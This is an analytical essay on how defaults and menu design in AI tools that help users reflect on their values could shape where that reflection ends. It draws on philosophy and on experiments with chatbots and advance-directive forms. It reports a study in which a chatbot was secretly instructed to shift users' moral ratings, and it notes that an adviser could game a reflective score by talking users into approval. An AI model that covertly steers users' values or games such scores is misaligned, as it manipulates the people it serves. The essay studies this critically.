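# Defaults and menu design when users choose how an AI helps them reflect on their values

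## Reflection procedures and the proposal to let users choose one

AI systems that advise people, choose content for them or act on their behalf need some measure of what those people want. Many systems use behaviour, such as what a person clicks on or how long they watch, and others use what the person says at the time. A more demanding aim is to act on what the person would want after careful reflection, with good information and enough time to think. A system with that aim needs a procedure for the reflection, and different procedures may lead the same person to different values. One proposal is to let each user pick the procedure. The system's designers would still decide which options to offer, how to describe them and which procedure runs when the user doesn't pick one. How much control this leaves with the designers depends on where reflection leads, which is a philosophical question,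 and on how people choose from menus, which is an empirical one.

### Why clicks and statements fall short

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The host can't tell which from looking at the bowl, and even a kind host who guesses wrong will make things worse.

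Their model of an online platform quantifies the same mistake. A user views items one after another. After each item, the user can still gain from the session with probability q, and once the gains stop, they don't resume. Until then, an item is worth v on average. Viewing any item means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. With probability p, an item also triggers the user's impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next one without really deciding to. Under these assumptions, the user views an average of 1/(1 − q) worthwhile items, followed by an average of p/(1 − p) worthless ones.

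As a made-up example, let q = 0.9, v = 2 and W = 1. If p is 0.5, the average session runs to 11 items and leaves the user 9 units better off. If the platform finds more gripping content and p rises to 0.9, the average session runs to 19 items and leaves the user 1 unit better off. A platform that judged itself by session length would count this as a great success, even if it only wanted the user to be happy.

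Asking people what they want helps only if they stop to work out an answer. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) call the preferences that emerge as people consider their goals and how they want to spend their attention "reflective preferences". They built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts users to reflect while they scroll and then reshapes the feed to match. In a ten-day trial with fifteen people, some received the prompts and the others used a version where they had to take the initiative themselves. Videos that users wanted to see made up 49.3% of the feed with the prompts and 20.3% without them. People with prompts revised their preferences 11.50 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group.

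Fifteen people is a very small sample, and taste in short videos is very different from a person's values. Still, the trial suggests that how much people reflect depends heavily on whether the software prompts them to. The extension also proposed new preferences to its users, so some of the preferences they ended up with may have come from the extension.

Anthropic has adopted a version of this aim too, for its general-purpose assistant Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values the company intends for its Claude models, counts a user's reliance on the model as acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on it in that way. It also warns the model against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. In its example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. That person would probably say the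 same after a week's thought.

Kleinberg and his co-authors assume that the thoughtful side of a user already has settled preferences, which the impulsive side obstructs. That seems right for eating chips, but a person who wonders how much she owes to strangers and how much to her family may have no settled view to uncover. Preferences can change even in ordinary use of AI help. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes users who revise and sometimes rebuild their preferences once they see the consequences of decisions that an AI supported. If reflection partly forms the preferences it is supposed to find, the way a person reflects matters a good deal.

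### What a reflection procedure is

The vocabulary for reflection procedures comes from Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last post in a series on ethics without objective moral truths. Gloor asks what a person could be morally uncertain about if there were no such truths. He answers that they could be uncertain about their idealised values, meaning what they would value if they were "perfectly wise and informed".

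A reflection procedure is a specified way for a person to work out what they value. It consists of a reflection environment and a reflection strategy. The environment is the set of resources and options the person has while reflecting, such as information, time, AI help and other people. The strategy is how the person uses them, including what they ask, what they hold fixed and when they stop. The endpoint is the set of values the person holds when the procedure ends.

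In Gloor's own favourite environment, the person lives somewhere pleasant, such as a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser that knows the schools of philosophy and tries to advise neutrally. They can talk to simulations of historical figures, or run virtual-reality experiments with copies of their younger self, for instance to see what they would have come to value if they had read the blog LessWrong before the philosopher Peter Singer instead of after. The only requirement is that they end by giving the adviser a precise statement of their values.

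Two people in that mansion could still behave very differently. One with a conservative strategy would protect their existing convictions and use the resources to fill in the rest, while one with an open-minded strategy would try to learn as much as possible before committing to anything. Gloor places these strategies on a spectrum and thinks no point on it is best for everybody, partly because people differ in their intellectual histories and in how much they need questions settled. He does think the extremes are bad for nearly everyone. A person who stays entirely open-minded never reaches an endpoint, so even someone with an open-minded strategy has to start forming convictions at some stage.

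### Why good procedures may end in different values

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose work Gloor quotes and a lead author of the Claude constitution, has questioned whether such procedures lead to a single endpoint. He is challenging the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. On this view, the endpoint determines what the person ought to care about, so having several endpoints would be awkward.

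He begins with a robot whose goal sits in one identifiable part of its program. Engineers could make the robot smarter and better informed, then check that the goal had not changed. Humans have no such part, because their beliefs, wants and habits of reasoning are tangled together. The procedure is supposed to make these coherent, so nobody can test it by checking whether it left the person's values intact, and on the view in question the values that count are the ones it produces.

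One reason to expect different endpoints is path dependence, which means that the endpoint varies with the order or manner of reflection, even for the same person with the same information. Two copies of a person might read the same books and have the same experiences, but reach very different endpoints because the order differed. Ordinary life often works like this, as in Carlsmith's example of someone who meets a partner who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, moves to another state with her, reads Seneca and falls in with libertarians. Gloor describes a mechanism that could produce the same effect in careful reflection. If a person's attachment to their principles strengthens every time their views fit together, they will already be more attached to the principles they met early when they encounter a rival.

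Information also leaves some conflicts unresolved. Carlsmith describes a woman who wants her co-worker to fail and wishes she did not want it. She could learn every fact about the co-worker and the origins of her own spite, and those facts would not settle which desire should give way. The same goes for someone who finds a simple moral principle attractive and one of its implications repugnant. Carlsmith argues, in the spirit of David Hume, that if partial knowledge of the world cannot determine what a person should want for its own sake, complete knowledge cannot either. Two fully informed versions of the woman might therefore resolve the conflict in opposite ways without either being mistaken about the facts.

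In a sharper case, about what reflection should include, he imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and has to decide whether to read it as part of her reflection. She may regard the book as a kind of brainwashing before she reads it, but she would regard it as a source of insight afterwards. There are reasons to favor a procedure that includes the novel and reasons to favor one that excludes it, and the two would lead her to opposite values.

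These arguments show that endpoints could differ, but not how often or by how much. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that a wide range of sensible procedures would converge if people reflected for long enough. Even if they didn't, the endpoints might agree on a great deal. Hardly any plausible version of a person would conclude that they should devote their life to eating bricks, so reflection could still rule out some conclusions. I think divergence is more likely on questions where thoughtful people already disagree after long study, such as how to weigh family against strangers.

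### Handing the choice to the user

If different reflection procedures do lead a person to different values, whoever chooses the procedure partly determines which values the person ends up with. A designer can have this influence without intending it or knowing which values the procedure favors. The influence is limited by how much the results differ between procedures, so a person with firm convictions who reflects conservatively might arrive at the same values whatever the designer does.

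Writing the aim down formally does not remove these decisions. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) scores a course of events, τ, by how it looks from the person's preferences at the time of evaluation, θ_T:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)

The score is high if the person, looking back at time T, would prefer some readily available revision of what happened, and low if they are content with it. Someone still has to specify how to elicit that judgement, which parts of the history count as open to revision, and when T is. Using this score alone is also a problem because it depends on the preferences the person has at the end. An adviser that talked its users into approving of whatever happened would get a very good (that is, low) score.

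The proposed answer is to let each user pick the procedure. Three considerations support it, and the most obvious is consent. A user who knowingly chose a style of reflection has agreed to be influenced that way, and has less reason to complain that somebody else chose their values. Consent may count for more here than elsewhere. Carlsmith, in a passage Gloor quotes, holds that a person's hypothetical selves have authority over them only if the person grants it.

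Another consideration is that people want different things from AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found that people disagree about how human-like a model should be and how strict its guardrails should be. Nearly everyone says they favour truthfulness, but even that they define in conflicting ways. The paper is about AI behaviour in general, so applying it to reflection procedures is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because people who disagree about what counts as truthful will probably also disagree about what counts as a complete briefing or a fair question.

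Finally, if no procedure is privileged, a designer who imposes one on everybody has no good reason to give a user who would have preferred another. On its own, this argument supports assigning procedures by lottery just as well as letting users choose. It favours user choice only when combined with an appeal to consent.

Carlsmith also cautions that a person's preferences about procedures may be as unsettled as their other values, and might vary with the weather, what they had for breakfast or the books they happen to have read. If so, the screen layout might also affect which procedure they choose.

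### Four options on a screen

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an assistant offers its users four ways to think through a question about their values:

- (A) a dialogue in which the assistant mainly asks questions;
- (B) a full factual briefing, followed by time to think;
- (C) a panel of simulated viewpoints that argue and then vote;
- (D) a coach that compares users with the person they say they want to be.

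The designer has preselected one of the procedures, and a user who presses "continue" gets it. Suppose a woman is deciding how much of her income to give to charities abroad and how much to her ageing parents. Under A, she might notice that her reasons don't fit her past choices. Under B, the cost of a malaria net or a care home might matter most to her. C would give her a tally, and D would hold her to an ideal she named at the start. She might give different amounts in each case, though this is a guess about a hypothetical person.

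Real proposals come close to several of these options. *Design Sketches* (January 2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, describes tools to help people make decisions they would endorse. One tool, "reflection scaffolding", is almost exactly option A. An AI coach lets the user do most of the talking, asks probing questions and sometimes pushes back. It helps the user separate what they want from what they think they should want, and it builds a psychological map of the user. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a similar dialogue, in which a language model helps users put their values into words so that an AI agent can act on them.

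Forethought also sketches a "deep briefing" tool, which resembles B, and "guardian angels", which warn users who are about to act against their stated values. The guardian angels apply the same standard as D, but they step in just as the user is about to act. Option C most resembles ideas from philosophy, where writers on idealised values have imagined parliaments of viewpoints, or many copies of one person who debate and vote.

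The note does not describe a menu. In its proposal for combining the tools, the AI system brings in whichever one would make most sense, so the system, and therefore its designers, choose the procedure. Forethought adds that many people already use ordinary chatbots for something close to reflection scaffolding. Unless those people ask for a different approach, they get the chatbot's default style of questioning.

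Researchers who study how people choose use the term "choice architecture" for the way someone presents options, including defaults, wording, order and grouping. A default is the option that takes effect if the user doesn't select another, like the preselected procedure when the woman presses "continue". Framing is how the designer names, describes, orders and compares the options without changing the options themselves. For example, Forethought suggests that "catching silly mistakes" may be a better frame for guardian angels than "enhancing human judgement", because people could find the tool paternalistic.

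The menu is the set of procedures on offer, including how the designer groups them and how finely they are divided. A nudge is a change in presentation that predictably alters choices without removing options or significantly changing incentives. Preselecting B instead of A would be a nudge if it reliably led more users to choose B, since users could still select any of the other three procedures with one click.

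More than one company can control the menu and its defaults. In the arrangement Askell and colleagues describe for Claude, Anthropic sets bounds on the model's behaviour. Operators, the businesses that build products on the model, can change its defaults within those bounds, and users can adjust the behaviour further as far as the operator allows. Two operators using the same model could therefore both offer the four-option screen but preselect different procedures for their customers.

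## When presentation changes where reflection ends

Suppose one company preselects the dialogue (A) on the four-option screen and another preselects the factual briefing (B). The preselection affects what users end up valuing only if three conditions hold: it changes which procedure some people pick, those people would reach different endpoints under the two procedures, and they don't later undo the difference by switching procedures or reflecting again.

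### How far a default could move the outcome

The share of users who end up with some value X is a weighted average. For each procedure i, let s_i be the share of users who pick it, and r_i the share of those users whom it leads to X. Then:

share ending at X = Σ s_i × r_i

In this example, which uses invented numbers, users choose between only two ways of reflecting with an AI, A and B. A leads 70% of its users to the view that family comes before strangers abroad, and B leads 40% of its users to that view. 65% of users pick A when it is the default, and 30% pick it when B is the default.

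- A is the default: 0.65 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 59.5%
- B is the default: 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 49%

Changing the default from B to A therefore raises the share of users ending at X from 49% to 59.5%. This 10.5-point difference is the 35-point change in how many people pick A, multiplied by the 30-point gap between the procedures. The effect would be zero if A and B led everyone to the same endpoint, or if the default swayed nobody. It would fall to about 5 points if half of the swayed users later moved to a procedure they had chosen for their own reasons.

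Assuming that nobody avoids an option because it is preselected, 30% of these users pick A under either default, 35% pick B under either default, and 35% take whatever the designer preselected. The default affects only this last group, so its effect depends on how far apart A and B would lead them. They might be in a hurry and get little out of any procedure. If A and B differed by only 10 points for them, the default would move the total by 3.5 points. They might instead be the people with the least settled views, and the gap could then be larger than 30 points. An experiment that randomly assigns everybody to A or B measures the average gap for all users, which could be larger or smaller than the gap for this group.

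Changes can also cancel out in the total. Suppose half of the swayed users would reach X only with A, and the other half only with B. The default then has no effect on the share ending at X, even though it changes the view each of those users ends up with.

### Shifts that fade and shifts that last

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to comparing A with B. The researchers gave 200 US adults real dilemmas from people seeking advice online, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes their current one. Each participant wrote advice on three dilemmas in one session. After each dilemma, they read short descriptions of people with various values and rated how similar they were to each person. The researchers used these ratings to calculate how much weight each participant gave to personal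 values, such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and concern for others.

Only the second dilemma involved AI. A quarter of the participants read a fixed, AI-written text setting out the considerations. The others talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and never to recommend an action or advocate a value.

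Compared with the readers, the people who talked to a model shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). They rated achievement and status higher, but did not rate concern for others much lower. After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the difference between the groups was close to zero.

A conversation and a text led people to different priorities, but the difference lasted only minutes. It may not have come from the style of reflection, because the conversations took longer and gave people more time to think. The text also contained less than a full briefing, since it only restated what was already in the dilemma. The participants were advising strangers, so they had less at stake than someone deciding about her own parents. At the end of the session, people who had talked to a model still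 differed less from one another in how strongly they ranked some values above others. There was no detectable narrowing in which values they ranked higher.

The experiment found no difference between the effects of the three models, though it could have missed a small one. This suggests that choosing among assistants with the same instructions may matter less than choosing between talking and reading.

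Other experiments have found longer-lasting shifts, but with models that took a side. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from consequences. Their 124 participants judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. A harmful act produced the better overall outcome in only half of the dilemmas. The researchers compared answers across the two halves to score each person separately on avoiding harm as a rule and on concern with outcomes. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on rules and 0.98 on outcomes. Two weeks later, they still differed by 0.53 and 0.73.

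Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to push their ratings towards the other end of the scale. The average rating for acts they had rated as seriously immoral fell from 7.48 to 6.98 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.81 two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. Ratings did not detectably change after chats with a control bot that avoided moral topics.

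Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean as a cause of this movement. It was a possible cause because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, and extreme ratings usually become less extreme when people repeat them. Participants found the persuading chatbot no more convincing than the control bot, which suggests that they didn't notice its influence and so were unlikely to correct for it.

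Active persuasion is an obvious reason why these shifts lasted and the one in *Deflecting the Value Compass* didn't, but the measurements also differed. In both two-week follow-ups, participants answered questions about the same cases they had discussed, so some may just have been remembering their earlier verdicts. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questionnaire items each time, which is a harder test.

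In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues asked 274 people to rate 11 public policies that the chatbots had not discussed. Talking to the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's inclination towards rules, which in turn made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. The consequence-based chatbot had no such effect on any of them. Participants rated the policies straight after the discussions, so the experiment could not show whether the effect lasted. These experiments provide some evidence that shifts can last two weeks and some that shifts can carry over to new questions, but none found a shift that did both, as a lasting endpoint would have to.

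These results can be roughly compared with the invented example if scores follow a bell curve and a person counts as ending at X when they score above the midpoint between the two groups' averages. A difference of 0.53 standard deviations then puts about 60% of one group and 40% of the other at X, a gap of 21 points. A difference of 0.73 gives a gap of 28 points. The 30-point gap between A and B is slightly larger than the gap two chatbots produced after two weeks by reasoning from opposed moral theories. Two procedures that both aimed to be neutral would probably differ by less.

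A temporary shift could still have lasting consequences if the system records the user's values at the wrong moment. An assistant might ask for a precise statement of values, as the adviser does in Gloor's mansion. If it asked at the end of a ten-minute conversation and relied on the answer for a year, a temporary shift would affect a year of decisions. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation, or again after a delay, to avoid mistaking a temporary shift for a lasting one.

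### Would good procedures converge?

A defender of user choice could reply that good procedures would converge in the long run, a possibility Carlsmith takes seriously. The default then wouldn't matter as long as every option on the menu was good. The temporary shift after talking to a model fits this reply quite well, since the talkers and the readers converged again within one task.

Research on reflective dialogue gives less support to the idea that presentation changes where reflection ends. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law asked 21 people to teach a system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. They judged an agent that collects apples in a small grid of orchards, where some of the apples are on land that belongs to others. The system guessed which features a person was relying on, suggested alternatives, and asked whether they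 mattered. Several participants revised their definitions after seeing alternatives they hadn't considered, while others kept their original views. Suggesting different features might have led some of them to different definitions, but the study did not test this because everybody had the same kind of dialogue.

Participants then labelled the same 50 scenes as respectful or not and still disagreed a good deal, with agreement of 0.336 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas about self-driving cars, and their agreement was 0.460. This is weak evidence against convergence because the reply is about one person under different procedures. Two people may disagree after excellent reflection because they care about different things.

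Blair and colleagues also found that the reflective dialogue improved predictions of how participants would label the scenes, from 59% to 68% accuracy in the orchard study and from 53% to 65% in the car study. They take this as evidence that reflection helps people communicate their preferences. But participants labelled the scenes after the dialogue, so the predictions could also have improved if the dialogue had moved their values towards its own suggestions.

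It is also hard to define a good procedure without assuming the answer. If "good" means "leads to the shared endpoint", the reply is true by definition and doesn't help a designer. The best-known independent candidate is wide reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts moral judgements, general principles and background theories against one another until they fit together. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) points out that the method isn't presented as a step-by-step procedure. Two designers could follow it faithfully and still start with different cases, or suggest different adjustments when a principle conflicts with a judgement.

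A designer could test for convergence inexpensively on simulated users, but agreement among them would be poor evidence that real users converge. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of AI personas ended in agreement more often than the human groups they were imitating, although the task involved reasoning rather than values.

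A better test would randomly assign people with a real decision to make to two non-directive procedures, give them the same information, and ask them new questions months later. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes part of such a design, comparing two versions of a reflection assistant for people in the middle of a big life decision. Both use the same language model, but only one adapts its questions to how the user has been reflecting. Even the full test could compare only groups, because nobody can go through the second procedure unaffected by the first. It would miss individual differences that cancel out across the group.

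Long-run convergence might not help users much anyway. The orchard dialogues took 16 minutes on average. If two procedures agree only after years of reflection, and an assistant acts on the result of one session, that result still depends on which procedure the user used.

### How an early choice affects later ones

Users could correct a poor choice of procedure the next time they reflect, but by then the first session may have changed what they want from the second. *Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, offers a way to describe this. In their model, x is the state of the world at time t, θ is the person's preferences, b is their beliefs and a is the AI's action. A further term, m, stands for the interaction structure, which includes how the system presents information and frames options:

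(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

A person's next preferences depend, with some randomness, on everything in the current step, including how the system presents things. Kanwal and Tran separate m from a because designers and institutions set m, whereas the AI's learned policy determines a. A preselected procedure belongs to m. It affects the user's preferences in the first session, and those changed preferences then influence which procedure the user chooses next. Kanwal and Tran also cite psychological research in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Most people choosing among four reflection procedures they have never tried probably have weak or uncertain preferences.

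Kanwal and Tran don't think designers can avoid influencing preferences, so they propose limiting the influence. One of their constraints compares a person's expected preferences under the actual system with those under a reference system, and caps both the total distance and the change at each step. Applying it here would require choosing a reference screen. A version that averaged over all users would also miss people moving in opposite directions. The framework is conceptual and presented without an experiment, so it leaves open how strongly one choice affects the next.

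Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured a similar effect in a different setting. Participants said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect appeared whether people had first wanted a human or an AI. In a separate 28-day study with 981 people, daily conversations with ChatGPT also shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

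If choices of reflection procedure were as habit-forming as the choices behind the 25-point difference, about a quarter of a default's effect would carry over to the next choice. If a default led 35 more users in every 100 to choose A and the designer then removed it, the increase would shrink to about 9 at the next choice and about 2 at the one after. On these borrowed numbers, the effect of a single early default wears off fairly quickly. But a default that stays in place influences users every session, and a system that preselects each user's last procedure turns the first default into a standing one.

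The same experiments suggest that a default may have less effect than the arithmetic implies. People who asked for an AI and got one rated the conversation more highly than people who asked for a human and got an AI, although the AI's replies were about equally empathetic in both cases. Users who get a procedure by default might likewise engage with it less than users who chose it, and so be changed less by it.

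### Small effects across many users

A default that raised the share of users who end at X by one percentage point would be almost impossible to detect in experiments of this size, and it might make no difference to 99 users out of 100. But among ten million users, it would mean 100,000 more people holding X. Ten million is a realistic number of users for an AI product. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate that 900 million people use ChatGPT every week.

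A small effect matters more when it reaches a large population, even though it is no worse for any single person, because people's values also feed into elections, charitable giving and public policy, where totals matter. Lyu and colleagues make a similar point about decisions such as how to allocate healthcare. Human advisers also have leanings, but those of a thousand different counsellors will partly cancel out. A single default in a popular assistant pushes everyone it sways towards the same procedure, so any leaning in that procedure adds up.

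Such a push could also be hard to spot. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, all three groups who talked to a model moved in the same direction, but the advice they wrote did not become detectably more alike. A company that checked only whether its users' writing was becoming more similar would have missed the shift. Asking users how much they liked the assistant wouldn't have helped much either, because Rahman and colleagues found that these ratings did not reliably predict whose values had moved.

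## How a preselected procedure gets chosen

A default can change where reflection ends only if it changes which procedure people pick. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for reflection procedures, so any estimate has to start from the effects of other defaults and adjust for what is unusual about this choice. The adjustment depends on why people keep a preselected option. Researchers usually give three reasons: switching takes effort, the preselected option looks like advice, and giving it up feels like a loss.

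### Effort, advice and loss

Changing the default takes one click on the four-option screen, but many products require more. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 examples, from 53 apps and programs, of interfaces that push people towards AI features. They also noted that users of the social network X need five steps to stop the company training AI on their data. Designers decide how many steps there are, so they can make this route weak if they want to.

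Effort influences the choice more than the single click needed to switch suggests, because most of the effort goes into working out which option to click. Few people have tried either a long dialogue about their values or a panel of simulated viewpoints, and they can't tell from a two-line description what an hour of each would be like. They may accept the default for now and plan to compare the others later, but many never will. However, a chatbot user can change procedure halfway through by asking for fewer questions and more facts.

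People who can't compare the options themselves may also assume that whoever preselected one had a good reason. This is probably the strongest of the three routes for reflection procedures. An assistant that has given someone good answers about tax and medication will seem like an expert on reflection too, though nobody has shown that it is. If the screen says that the assistant picked this procedure for this particular user, the default is close to personal advice.

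Users who suspect the designer's motives will not take a default as a recommendation. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from automatically passing free users' harder questions to a slower "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default* quotes a company note saying the change was meant "To maximise choice". Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, said it was meant to save money. Readers who believed Gizmodo had no reason to think the new default was the best setting for them. A default reflection procedure that happened to keep users talking longest would invite the same suspicion.

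The third route depends on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Suppose a user thinks that the factual briefing (B) would teach her more than the dialogue (A), which is worth 5 units to her, but would help her less with her own reasoning, which costs her 3. If she compares the two from scratch, B wins by 2. Now suppose that she treats the default as something she already has, and that losses count double:

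- A is the default: moving to B is worth 5 − (2 × 3) = −1, so she stays with A.
- B is the default: moving to A is worth 3 − (2 × 5) = −7, so she stays with B.

In general, a user switches from the default only if the gains are more than λ times the losses, where λ is the weight she gives losses relative to gains. Experimental estimates of λ have often been around 2.

A first-time user has never had procedure A and may not feel she is giving anything up, so this route is probably weak at first but should get stronger with use. Someone whose coach (D) has kept a record of her ideals for a year would have to start again if she switched procedures. Products that remember the last setting add to this effect. Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) reproduces an OpenAI note, according to which automatic switching between models is on by default if a paying user's last chat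 had it on.

Loss aversion could also lead users to reject the default. A religious user may see her present values as what she stands to lose, and turn down a preselected panel of rival viewpoints because it might unsettle those values.

Strong preferences weaken all three routes. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, give the example of drug coverage under Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. The default was an annual deductible of $250, but most people chose plans with no deductible because they knew they disliked deductibles. Someone with firm values may not have equally firm opinions about procedures. A lifelong vegetarian knows what she thinks about eating meat, but she may not care whether she thinks it over with a coach or a panel, so a default could still easily change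 her choice of procedure.

The same paper explains that people often have no settled preference because they make some choices rarely and get little chance to learn whether they chose well. Choosing a reflection procedure is an extreme case. A saver with a bad pension can at least check the balance, but a person who comes out of a dialogue valuing family above strangers can't see what she would have valued after the briefing instead, and she judges the result by values the dialogue helped to form.

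### Patients setting goals for their own care

The closest evidence comes from advance directives, documents in which people state what medical care they would want if they became unable to decide. Patients rarely fill one in, they get almost no feedback, and their choices depend on what they value.

Halpern and his colleagues recruited 132 outpatients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania who were at least fifty and had an incurable disease of the lungs or another part of the chest. They randomly gave each patient one of three forms with the same options. Patients could choose an overall plan that prioritized living longer or one that prioritized relief from pain and suffering, and they could accept or decline five treatments, such as a feeding tube. One form had the comfort options already marked, another had the life-extending options marked, and the standard form had nothing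 marked. To reject a marked option, patients crossed it out and initialled another line.

A larger trial from the same research programme, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), used the same three kinds of form at 20 clinics in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh. It randomised 515 seriously ill patients, about three quarters of whom had cancer, and analysed 492 of them. The percentages are the share who chose comfort as their overall goal:

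| | Comfort preselected | Nothing preselected | Life extension preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, patients who returned the form (94) | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| 2013, all patients (131) | 50% | 47% | 31% |
| 2020, patients who returned the form (264) | 63.5% | 49.5% | 37.5% |
| 2020, all patients (492) | 33.9% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

Among patients who returned the form, switching the default from life extension to comfort raised the share choosing comfort by 34 percentage points in the first trial and 26 in the second. The differences in the rows for all patients are smaller because everyone who never returned a form is counted as not choosing comfort. Halpern and colleagues consider that assumption implausible, but this way of counting is still relevant to software because many people who open a reflection tool will also leave without finishing.

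If no patient rejected an option because it was preselected, the 2013 figures suggest that about 43% would have chosen comfort under either default, 23% would have chosen something else under either default, and 34% would have followed whichever default they were given. The 34% is close to the 35% in the invented example with procedures A and B, but with only 94 patients the true figure could be much higher or lower. A simple calculation from the second trial's counts gives a more precise estimate, a difference of 26 points with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 40.

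The defaults also affected choices about specific treatments in the first trial. With comfort preselected, 54% declined a feeding tube, compared with 26% when life extension was preselected. For resuscitation, the figures were 42% and 20%. Differences for intensive care, ventilation and dialysis were in the same direction, but could have been due to chance.

After patients returned their forms, a researcher phoned them, explained what a default was and how the other forms differed, read their choices back and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only two of the 95 did. One sent in a new form that changed the person who would make decisions for him but not his goals, and the other never sent one. Two months later, satisfaction with the planning was above 4.5 out of 5 in every group, with no significant differences.

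This is some evidence against the idea that people keep defaults mainly because they take them as advice. Patients had learned beforehand, from the nurse and the consent form, that their form would be chosen at random, and the phone call made clear that the marked boxes were not a doctor's recommendation. They still kept their choices. Effort doesn't obviously explain this either, since the form needed two witnesses or a notary whichever boxes they picked, and the researchers encouraged them to involve their families and physicians.

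Halpern and his colleagues conclude that many patients had no deep-seated preference. They may be right, but the phone call is a weak test. By then the patients had signed a legal document, perhaps after discussing it with their families, and changing it would have meant getting new signatures. People also tend to stand by decisions they have made. An explanation before the choice might have had more effect.

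In the first trial, the marked option was always at the top of the list, so the 34 points reflect the combined effect of marking and position. The standard form also listed comfort first, which may have made the comfort default's effect look smaller.

*Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports a similar pattern among Chinese cancer patients, who were much more inclined towards life extension. When life extension was the default, 66.0% chose it, compared with 32.6% when comfort was the default. But on two versions of the form with no default, 58.1% and 37.2% chose life extension, so something other than preselection, perhaps only chance, could also shift the answers by about 20 points.

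*Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* gives some reason to doubt that the effect would shrink if patients thought harder. In that randomised trial, researchers encouraged some seriously ill hospital patients to deliberate about life support and made others answer intuitively. The two groups had similar preferences across four medical scenarios. The trial didn't vary the default, so it shows only that asking people to deliberate may not change what they choose.

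The 2020 trial also followed patients for a median of 18 months. The defaults had changed what patients wrote, but the researchers found no differences in where patients died, how often hospitals admitted them, their quality of life or the cost of their inpatient care. Median days alive and out of hospital were 554 with the comfort default and 550 with the life-extending one. A form affects treatment only if the patient loses the ability to decide and somebody consults it. A preselected reflection procedure can affect the user much more directly, because it starts as soon as they press "continue".

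Patients filling in these forms chose between outcomes they could partly imagine, such as more pain or less time to live. Users of a reflection tool would choose between ways of thinking, probably in seconds and without asking anybody. Both differences suggest that users would accept the default more often than the patients did. But people who open a reflection tool may be unusually interested in how they reflect, and so more willing to consider the other options.

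### Pensions and the average default

The best-known default effects are in retirement saving. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US company that stopped requiring new employees to sign up for its pension plan and instead enrolled them automatically, with the choice to opt out. Participation was 86% among these employees and less than half among similar employees hired before the change. Many of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the default contribution of 3% of pay and the default investment, a cautious fund, although few earlier employees had picked that combination.

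This effect is larger than in either advance-directive trial and probably overstates what a preselected procedure could do. Employees who did nothing under the old system stayed out of the plan, so the change brought in everyone who had meant to sign up but hadn't. Someone facing the four-option screen has already sat down to reflect and only has to choose how.

Later work also suggests that the pension effect is smaller in the long run. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine US plans and accounted for employees changing jobs, often withdrawing their savings when they leave, and in many cases opting out of scheduled contribution increases. It found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only about 0.6% of income, and automatic increases added about 0.3%.

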